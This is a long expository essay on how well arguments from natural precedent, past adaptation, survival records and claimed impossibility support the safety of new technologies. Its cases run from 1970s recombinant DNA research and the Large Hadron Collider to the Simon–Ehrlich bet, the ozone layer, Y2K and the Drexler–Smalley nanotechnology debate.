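Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard Medical School, made the fullest case for natural precedent in a January 1977 lecture, which The Harvard Crimson printed as *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*. His subject was "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria. He said that gut bacteria live among DNA from the dying cells of the gut lining, and that bacteria in carcasses have "a veritable feast of DNA". Bacteria can absorb loose DNA, though mammalian DNA only very rarely, so he argued that this general kind of recombinant must have arisen innumerable times over millions of years. If any had thrived, biologists would find stretches of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*, but they don't. If some were causing disease unnoticed, laboratories could hardly add much, since human bodies produce something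 like 10²⁰ to 10²² bacteria a day.

That last number counts all bacteria, but the comparison needs the number that have taken up mammalian DNA. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10¹⁵ does so and keeps it. Davis's lower figure then gives 100,000 natural recombinants a day. A ten-litre laboratory culture can hold about 10¹³ bacteria, nearly all of them recombinant. At that rate, nature would take about 270,000 years to produce as many. Most of the bacteria in the culture are copies of one combination, so nature has probably still produced a far greater variety. But a laboratory can make one combination in enormous quantity, and the size of a dose affects whether it makes someone ill. Berg and colleagues were sensible to defer cultures of more than ten litres when the bacteria could make a harmful product.

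Natural selection also doesn't rule out every danger. A bacterium that poisons its host but competes badly with its neighbours would leave no trace in nature, yet it could hurt a laboratory worker who swallowed enough of it. Davis accepted this and treated the chance of infecting a worker separately from the chance of starting an epidemic. He had good evidence for the second. In 25 years of work on dangerous pathogens at Camp Detrick, the American biological warfare laboratory, 423 workers caught infections, but none infected anyone outside.

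Even if a shotgun experiment produced a toxic strain, Davis thought that a serious laboratory infection would have to overcome four obstacles at once. Simple precautions easily prevent gut infections, K-12 survives poorly outside the laboratory, foreign DNA usually burdens a bacterium, and the guidelines required a specially weakened form of K-12. But if the plasmid moved into a hardier strain, neither the weakness of K-12 nor the extra weakness of its disabled form would matter. One event could defeat two safeguards, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Davis recognized this and called such transfer the question that most needed investigation.

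Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, drew the opposite conclusion from the rarity of natural recombinants. He argued that if dangerous combinations of genes arise only sporadically in nature, research could increase the opportunities for them by many orders of magnitude, and that nobody could retrieve an organism once it had spread.

Natural gene exchange was sometimes harmful too. Bacteria picked up resistance genes from one another, antibiotics favoured the bacteria that had them, and patients suffered. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, recalls that plasmids carrying several resistance genes had become a major medical problem within barely a decade of doctors adopting antibiotics. Stanley Cohen was studying those plasmids when he and Herbert Boyer developed the standard way of cloning genes.

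### Three tests of the danger

In 1977 Cohen and his colleague Shing Chang tested whether living bacteria could join foreign DNA themselves. Researchers normally made recombinant DNA in a test tube, using an enzyme called EcoRI to cut the DNA before joining the pieces. Chang and Cohen instead used *E. coli* that produced EcoRI inside the cell. The bacteria cut DNA and joined the pieces in new combinations, some of which linked mouse DNA to plasmid DNA. Chang and Cohen concluded that recombinants made with EcoRI in the laboratory were selected instances of something that happens naturally.

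The experiment established that bacteria have the necessary machinery. It did not show how often they use it in the wild, because Chang and Cohen had treated the cells chemically to make them absorb DNA and used antibiotics to pick out the rare successes. But Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, and a demonstration that nature did the same thing was useful to scientists who opposed them. By then, several signers of the 1974 letter had concluded that their fears were exaggerated.

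In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. Volunteers had swallowed large doses of it, and it had disappeared within days. Researchers had also given it genes that help other strains of *E. coli* cause disease, without turning it into an effective pathogen. Talbot reports a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen. That consensus did not settle whether K-12 could pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria, the route that worried Davis.

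Researchers at the NIH, led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, tried a more direct test. They inserted the entire genome of polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses and can cause tumours, into K-12 and into phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They then fed the bacteria and phages to mice or injected them. In 1979 they reported that living bacteria carrying the viral DNA had infected none of the mice.

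In the phage experiments, Chan and colleagues found that recombinants with one copy of the viral genome never caused infection. Those with two copies could cause infection when injected, but were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself. No recombinant infected mice when given by mouth. The second copy probably matters because polyoma's genome is a ring. Inserting one copy breaks the ring, but a cell can recover a complete ring from two copies joined end to end.

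The critics Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the same tests had revealed a hazard, since some recombinants had proved infectious. They were right that the danger was not zero, but the sensible comparison is with polyoma itself, which virologists handled routinely, and by that standard the recombinants were very safe.

The choice of test is harder to defend. An article in Grist, reporting the work of the historian Susan Wright, quotes scientists at a planning meeting who wanted to avoid known pathogens for political reasons. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". A good result from an easy case is weaker evidence about the hard ones. The article also claims that the NIH group's weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the results never appeared in a major journal. This account is at best incomplete, because the group published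 tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979.

Less reassuringly, Stuart Levy found that deliberately disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than expected. By the end of 1979, nobody had tested whether these strains could pass genes to the oxygen-avoiding species that make up most gut bacteria.

### Why nothing went wrong

The NIH had already begun to relax the rules. Its revision of December 1978 lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some, including many that combined DNA from species already known to exchange it. In September 1979 the NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt a wide range of work with K-12. Talbot describes further changes about every three months, most reducing containment or the need for approval. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. In 1991 Fredrickson,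 who had issued the guidelines as director of the NIH, wrote that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared.

The hazard may always have been small, or containment and testing may have kept a real hazard under control. If strict containment had been preventing accidents, they should have become more common as laboratories relaxed it and did many more experiments, but they did not. For ordinary genes in K-12, this strongly favours the explanation that the hazard was small, and the Falmouth review and the polyoma tests also support it.

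The record provides much less evidence about the experiments that people feared most. Work with toxin genes and dangerous pathogens stayed under tighter controls, which may explain much of its safety. K-12 also complicates the distinction, because choosing a host that survives poorly outside the laboratory is itself a form of containment. The same experiments might have carried more risk if the standard laboratory bacterium had been a hardy strain from the human gut.

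Millions of successes also don't rule out a rare disaster. If each clone had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of making three million clones without one. Such a record is more than enough reassurance when a society can repair the harm, but when it can't, people need a reason to think the process itself is safe. The Falmouth review and the polyoma tests provided that reason for K-12.

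Testing showed regulators which rules they could drop, though it did not make any clone safer. The full pause had lasted about seven months. The optimists were mostly right about recombinant DNA in E. coli K-12, but Berg's group was still right to ask for the pause in 1974, because neither side had done the tests by then.

### When natural precedent is good evidence

Natural precedent is good evidence of safety only if the natural process matches the new technology in every respect that could make the technology dangerous. The process must also have happened more often, or in larger amounts, than the technology will add. And a disaster must have been able to leave survivors who could observe it, or a selection effect will bias the record.

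Particle physics offers a clear example of the argument that nature already does it. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have always struck the Earth, sometimes with more energy than the collider can produce. The collider was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic-ray proton with about 100,000 trillion electronvolts produces a collision of the same energy when it hits a proton at rest. In a safety review for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, John Ellis and four other physicists calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete collider programmes on the Earth alone.

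That easily satisfies the condition on amount, but the match in kind is imperfect. Anything a cosmic ray creates here keeps moving at close to the speed of light and may pass straight through the planet. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this difference in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Any black hole able to destroy the Earth on a timescale that matters to us would have destroyed such stars, but astronomers can still see old ones.

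Evidence from the stars also avoids the survivorship bias in the Earth's own record. If a distant star had vanished, astronomers would still be alive to notice, unless the disaster spread through space and destroyed them too. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed that exception in 2005. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed late, some 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

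Toby Ord and his colleagues used this same collider in their paper on flawed calculations to show that even a good safety argument may contain a mistake. The case for the collider is unusually strong because physicists looked for how cosmic rays differ from collider beams and found separate evidence that addressed the difference.

### Altered influenza viruses

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. An American advisory board first asked the teams to leave details out of their papers, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work for a year. Critics argued that an accident could start a pandemic. Kawaoka and others replied that influenza viruses mutate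 constantly in the wild, so such a strain might arise anyway, and that scientists needed to recognise the warning signs.

This use of natural precedent differed from Davis's. He had argued that nature made recombinants without disaster. Natural influenza, however, has caused repeated disasters, including the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions. The claim that nature could make a dangerous virus is a good reason to watch wild viruses and prepare vaccines, but a poor reason to accept a laboratory accident.

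Suppose a laboratory adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic. If the natural chance is one in 100, the laboratory increases the total risk by only 1%, and if the natural chance is one in a million, it multiplies the total by about 100. The expected number of extra deaths is the same in both cases. A high natural risk can still justify the research if the work helps people prepare, but then the argument depends on that benefit.

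Davis's record of laboratory infections that never spread isn't reassuring here either, because, as he had said himself, influenza spreads much more easily than gut infections. Later in 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned almost unchanged and spread around the world. Most researchers who have studied it suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident caused its return.

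In 2014, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples, the United States paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a special review of such proposals. The Biden administration announced a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to suspend federally funded work that they judged dangerous and to write a replacement within 120 days. They missed the deadline. These rules have tightened and loosened without any experiment establishing how large the risk is, whereas regulators steadily relaxed the rules for E. coli K-12 as evidence came in.

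### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria.

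The scientists worried mainly that mirror bacteria might largely escape the defences of people, animals and plants, which depend on recognising the shapes of molecules. The natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack mirror ones. If so, mirror bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. The scientists asked funders not to support work to create such organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, but they saw no reason to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

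Natural precedent offers no reassurance about mirror bacteria, because biologists know of no natural mirror organism. Davis could argue that successful recombinants would have left traces in *E. coli*, since they had presumably already arisen in nature. Mirror bacteria probably never have, because evolution works by small changes to existing organisms, and a cell can't reverse its molecules one at a time and stay alive. Their absence is therefore almost no evidence about whether they would thrive.

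A lack of precedent does not make a disaster likely. Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food it could use, and immune systems may recognise more than the 38 scientists who issued the warning expect. Researchers can study parts of both questions with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. But they can't repeat the approach of the 1970s, when researchers tested K-12 first and relaxed the rules as the results came in. K-12 had lived in laboratories for half a century before anyone gave it foreign DNA. To test a whole mirror bacterium, researchers would first have to create the organism that the 38 scientists want nobody to make.

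## The Simon–Ehrlich bet and the claim that societies always adapt

Mirror bacteria have no natural precedent, but optimists can still apply the adaptation argument to them, because its evidence is how well people have coped with quite different dangers, such as shortages and epidemics. The economist Julian Simon made the best-known version of this argument and bet money on it in 1980.

### How a shortage can lead to plenty

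Simon explained his reasoning in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, later revised). As population and incomes grow, people use more of a raw material and its price rises. The higher price rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, learns to use less, or invents a substitute. Many who try lose money, but eventually some succeed, and what they learned remains useful after the shortage ends. Simon therefore expected the material to end up cheaper than before the shortage.

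Rubber is one of Simon's neater examples. In *Bad Environmental and Resource Scares*, a chapter of the revised edition, he recounts how wild rubber ran short around 1900 and its price rose from 50 cents to $3. Growers responded by planting rubber trees. By 1910 the price was back to 50 cents, and it later fell to 20 cents. When a British and Dutch cartel tripled the price in the 1920s, chemists began work on synthetic rubber, and their research was ready to use when the Second World War cut off supplies.

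The same reasoning explains why forecasts of exhaustion so often fail. The usual method is to divide a material's known reserves by annual use. But known reserves include only discovered deposits that would be profitable to mine, and companies have little reason to look for more until they need them. In another chapter, *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, Simon reports that American copper reserves equaled 40 years of production in 1934 and 57 years in 1974, despite four decades of mining.

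Simon limited his claim to "a free society", where inventors can profit from solutions. His mechanism also requires a price that rises as the problem gets worse and enough time between the first sign of trouble and serious harm, and metals easily meet both requirements.

### The bet and its result

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected growing populations to use up the planet's resources. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Simon challenged him to pick any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

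On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price was higher in September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The Hoover Institution notes that these terms were lopsided, because Ehrlich's side could lose no more than the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

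Over the decade the world gained more than 800 million people, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Econlib gives the falls as 72% for tin, 57% for tungsten, 40% for chromium, 18% for copper and 3% for nickel. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 in 1990 dollars. That was worth about $365 in 1980 dollars, so the basket's real price had fallen by roughly 36%, not the 58% implied by the cheque's face value.

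Ehrlich did not change his mind. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), quotes him comparing Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and remarks, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. In making this comparison, Ehrlich assumes that a catastrophe is coming, which is what he had to prove.

### Other decades and other bets

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, but the actual bet happened to fall in one of the 15 worst periods for him. *Better lucky than good* (2022) analyses the bet as a financial trade and concludes that someone who chose the metals carefully should beat Simon more often than not. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich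 bet over different decades* (2025) scores each metal separately, one decade at a time, and finds a roughly even split between the two men.

These results are weaker evidence against Simon than they seem. The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and a coin could easily come up heads in six tosses out of ten. The form of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price over a decade while another halves, and both return to their starting prices over the next decade, neither has become scarcer over the twenty years. Yet $200 of each metal bought at the start of either decade would be worth $500 in total by the end of that decade, so Ehrlich would win both times.

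Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered, but both men's theories were about the long run, and over that period he was right about metals. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have changed little overall since 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich's expectation of rising scarcity. It does not quite support Simon's claim that prices end up lower, unless one compares them with wages. Pooley and Tupy (2018), who share Simon's optimism, made this comparison for a wider set of commodities and found that prices fell 64.7% relative to hourly income between 1980 and 2017.

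In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets on trends such as global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and said their offer was like betting on the state of the running track instead of on the athletes. Three researchers later scored the fifteen bets, the economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Truth Serum*. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three unclear. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won on everything except skin cancer.

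Both scores can be right, because welfare can improve for a long time while a danger builds up. Simon's measures show how well people have coped so far, while Ehrlich's include some problems they may face later. The buildup of carbon dioxide, for example, does not by itself reward anyone for preventing it, because most emitters pay nothing for their emissions.

Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation failed. The Genetic Literacy Project gives 29.7 million deaths in major famines in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. This comparison is a little unfair to him, since most of the earlier deaths occurred in China before he wrote his book. His defenders at the World Hunger Education Service point out that famines continued and that malnutrition has killed a great many children since, but he had predicted that famine would get much worse, and it didn't.

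One reason was the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding wheat and rice to poor countries. According to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Norman Borlaug, who led much of that work, agreed with Ehrlich about population in his Nobel lecture and called the new crops a temporary reprieve. The alarm also did harm. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) argues that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies, and in the mid-1970s India sterilised millions of men, many by coercion.

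### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Simon's mechanism applies to things with a price. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about danger in general. He compared resilience with anticipation, his term for predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. He thought resilience was usually better and that modern societies had neglected it.

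*Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, sets out Wildavsky's reasons. People can imagine many dangers but can't tell beforehand which are real, so every precaution against an imaginary danger uses up money and attention that could have helped with a real one. Forbidding a trial until someone can guarantee its safety also prevents people from learning from it. Wildavsky also argued that "richer is safer", meaning that growth makes people safer whatever the danger turns out to be.

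Wildavsky's example was a pair of earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed about 65 people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the next year. The example supports him less than it appears to, because much of the safety that came with wealth was prevention. California had tightened its building rules after an earthquake in Long Beach in 1933, and most of those who died in 1971 were in a veterans' hospital that dated from the 1920s. But Californians had learned which rules to write from the earlier earthquake, and Wildavsky recommended exactly this kind of learning.

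In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He could also point out that the accident did little harm outside the plant, and that within a year the nuclear industry had set up an institute to inspect reactors and share lessons among their operators.

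Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm rather than rely on resilience. He favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it. A decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

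That exception covers a first error that nobody could survive, but the worst accident with a new technology may be hard to predict as well as impossible to recover from. Wildavsky's advice for unpredictable dangers is to rely on resilience, but resilience is useless if no one is left to learn. Yet anyone can assert that a technology might end the world, so applying the exception requires some evidence of how the irreversible harm would happen. Where that evidence exists, people can still use trial and error if they can make the trials small enough to survive, as biologists did when they began with *E. coli* K-12. This fails when a small trial would not reveal what a large one would do.

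### The ozone layer

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker correctly lists the ozone hole among the global problems that people have dealt with.

For decades, refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic and extremely stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

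Molina and Rowland had not observed any loss of ozone, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production, and they soon strengthened it into a full phase-out.

Simon's mechanism could not have started this process, because CFCs were not running out and nobody owned the ozone layer or could charge for damage to it. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected regulation, and started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Once the treaty made CFCs scarce, events followed Simon's pattern. Prices rose, and companies found substitutes sooner than many of them had predicted.

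In 2009 a group led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. In the real world, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the planet and by the 2060s over Antarctica.

Some luck was also involved. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought it would have produced a catastrophic ozone hole worldwide during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

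Simon doubted the warning about the ozone layer. In *Bad Environmental and Resource Scares*, he listed the ozone hole among "definitely disproven threats", commenting that nobody had found a link between thinner ozone and skin cancer, and listed the ozone layer separately among unsettled questions. Unlike Simon, later optimists count the ozone layer as a success for adaptation, because governments took the warning seriously.

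### The year-2000 computer fault

To save memory, early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 many programs would behave as if it were 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. Pinker says the world spent $100 billion on repairs, and some estimates are several times higher. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

Pinker compares the programmers who took credit to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the absence of elephants. His evidence is that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble either. The economist John Quiggin similarly argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

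Comparing the prepared with the unprepared is the right test, and it suggests that people wasted much of the money. But countries that did little generally depended less on computers, and many ran software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. The fault was also real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. Large banks probably needed to fix their old core systems, while a shop with one computer could have waited.

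Engineers preparing for Y2K knew the exact date of the danger and could test a machine by setting its clock forward. People facing a new technology may lack these advantages. Most Y2K failures would also have been local and repairable, so Wildavsky's advice would have suited many of the people who overspent.

In both cases, people adapted largely by believing a warning and acting on it, though many overdid it the second time. The ozone story is good evidence that societies can respond well to warnings they take seriously, but it is a poor reason to ignore the next one, because the success came from acting on the warning.

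### What a record of survival can prove

Neither problem ended a society. For dangers that could, optimists often point out that none has done so yet. The world has lived with nuclear weapons, for example, for about 80 years. If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

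| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 80 years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

Eighty years without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 4%, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1%, which would still make a catastrophe more likely than not within a century. Someone who initially thought an annual risk of 1% and a risk of zero were equally likely should still give the 1% figure a probability of about 31% after those 80 years.

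A longer record is much more informative. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a constant annual extinction risk above about one in 67,000. That is reassuring about dangers as old as the species, such as asteroids or food shortages, but it has no bearing on dangers that people invented within living memory.

Near misses are often better evidence of the risk of catastrophe than survival is. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A record with many such incidents suggests a higher risk than an equally long record without any, although in each incident something also stopped the disaster.

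### Dangers that leave no observers

Even a long record can mislead, because a selection effect hides disasters with no survivors. In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, explained how this effect distorts estimates of how often asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions occur, since those estimates are based on traces of past events. They called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

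Suppose 100 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption during some period, and the inhabitants survive one such eruption in ten. Fifty planets have no eruption, and only five of the other fifty still have inhabitants. If geologists on the 55 inhabited planets pooled their findings, they would find a past eruption on five of them and put the chance at 9%, when it was really 50%. If the inhabitants survived only one eruption in a hundred, the estimate would be about 1%. So the record is least reliable for the deadliest events. The craters on the Moon give a fairer record, for the same reason that distant stars did in the debate about the collider.

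Simon relied on this kind of record in *The Grand Theory*, the chapter where he tried to explain why resources keep getting easier to obtain. He argued that if people had not evolved habits that increase their resources, "we would not still be here". This would be equally true of a society about to collapse. His evidence on prices and life expectancy does not have this weakness, because both could have been getting worse while he was alive to record them, and they were getting better. He also granted that conditions might change, as they did for the dinosaurs.

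Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. Some say they can't, because they could never have observed anything else. Others reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he would not have been alive to notice if they had hit him. For nuclear weapons, the answer makes little practical difference. The woman who started out 50% confident that the annual risk is 1% is now 31% confident if she counts her survival as evidence, and still 50% confident if she doesn't.

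### The record of failed doom forecasts

Optimists can reply that people have repeatedly predicted catastrophe and been wrong, which is a better argument than mere survival. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces such predictions from the 1920s to present fears about AI. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through aerial bombing. The war came and was terrible, but Europe recovered. Later generations expected radioactive fallout, overpopulation or the exhaustion of minerals to destroy civilisation.

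Selection effects don't fully explain this record of failed predictions, because mass famine in the 1970s would have left plenty of survivors to confirm that Ehrlich was right. The failures therefore count against forecasters who reason as he did, especially anyone who still divides known reserves by annual use to predict when a resource will run out.

How much past false alarms count against other warnings depends on what is listed as a false alarm. Simon's catalogue of disproven threats includes the claim that lead lowers children's intelligence, which later research has firmly confirmed. Such a list may also include dangers like ozone loss that people averted because someone warned them, or panics over novels and bicycles that were never forecasts of catastrophe. It can't include a correct prediction that everyone would die, because nobody would have survived to record it.

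Even if someone compiled a fair list of 30 catastrophe warnings and all of them had proved false, the record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about one in ten such warnings being true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's common rule of thumb for estimating a chance from an unbroken run would give the next warning a one in 32 chance of being true, or about 3%. That may be small enough to live with if society can repair the damage, but it is a large chance of losing everything.

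A record of false alarms makes the next alarm less informative, but it doesn't make that alarm evidence of safety. If people would predict doom equally often whether or not a danger was real, their predictions are not evidence either way, and we have to examine the danger itself. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend. In 1974 the warning that spray cans could damage the ozone layer must have sounded like one more scare, but the chemistry gave people reason to believe it.

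## Nanotechnology and the claims that it is impossible or can be shielded against

The best-known warning about nanotechnology, unlike the warning about ozone, was about a machine that experts could not agree was possible. Some optimists said it was physically impossible. Others said it was possible, but people could build defences against it first.

### Drexler's assemblers and active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers. Each would be smaller than most living cells and would build objects piece by piece, holding reactive molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where a design required. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) lists what Drexler expected from assemblers, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonisation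 of the solar system.

One assembler would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler expected assemblers to copy themselves. If copying takes 1,000 seconds, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, from one to more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough material.

Drexler feared that such a machine might feed on living things. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. He added that such machines could easily be unstoppable, "at least if we make no preparation".

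Drexler wanted to prepare by building a system of active shields, defensive machines that would patrol the environment for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells protect the body. He was cautious about this defence because he thought a dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a shield against all of them, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. He therefore wanted responsible democracies to develop assemblers first, confine the early work to tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone opened them, and use their lead to build the shield.

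The shield would also consist of molecular machines, so whoever builds it must first learn to build assemblers. From then until the shield works, the danger exists without a defence. The plan succeeds only if the leaders stay ahead for longer than the shield takes to build, and Drexler had no way to estimate either period.

### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, offered a simpler reassurance. He opened his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, by asking how soon Drexler's robots would appear, and replied, "The simple answer is never."

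The electrons that bond atoms together respond to every atom nearby. Smalley argued in his article that a robot placing one atom would therefore have to control the neighbouring atoms as well, with a separate manipulator arm for each. But the reaction happens in a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, and the arms are also made of atoms, so they can't all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom will often bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm can't release it in the right place.

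Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms within a molecule hold one another in place. Enzymes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom, and so do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. A machine that relied on them, he said, could make the kinds of materials found in living things, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. A machine that did equally precise chemistry without water would need methods that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler responded that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules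 together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of things anyone could reliably make this way was probably "very, very short".

Drexler was right that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is not an absolute barrier. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used a microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom, and in 2003 a Japanese group removed and replaced individual silicon atoms by mechanical contact. But both groups worked at very low temperatures and moved one atom or molecule at a time. Smalley's later objection, that the list of possible products was short, was better than his original one. Drexler's evidence that the method would work for a whole factory consisted mostly of calculations.

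Other observers were just as divided. Many participants at a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. A writer in *The New Atlantis* (2004) thought nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's design.

An argument that a technology is impossible is more reassuring the more designs it rules out. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the plans, because the conservation of energy rules out every design. Smalley ruled out one way of building an assembler and doubted that anyone would find another. That is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible. Drexler's open letter quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how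 long it will take, while those who call it impossible are "probably wrong".

### Why the two reassurances conflict

Smalley worried that frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology. He had read the best 30 essays from a group of Texas schoolchildren and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false claims of impossibility would eventually fail and expose researchers to a worse backlash.

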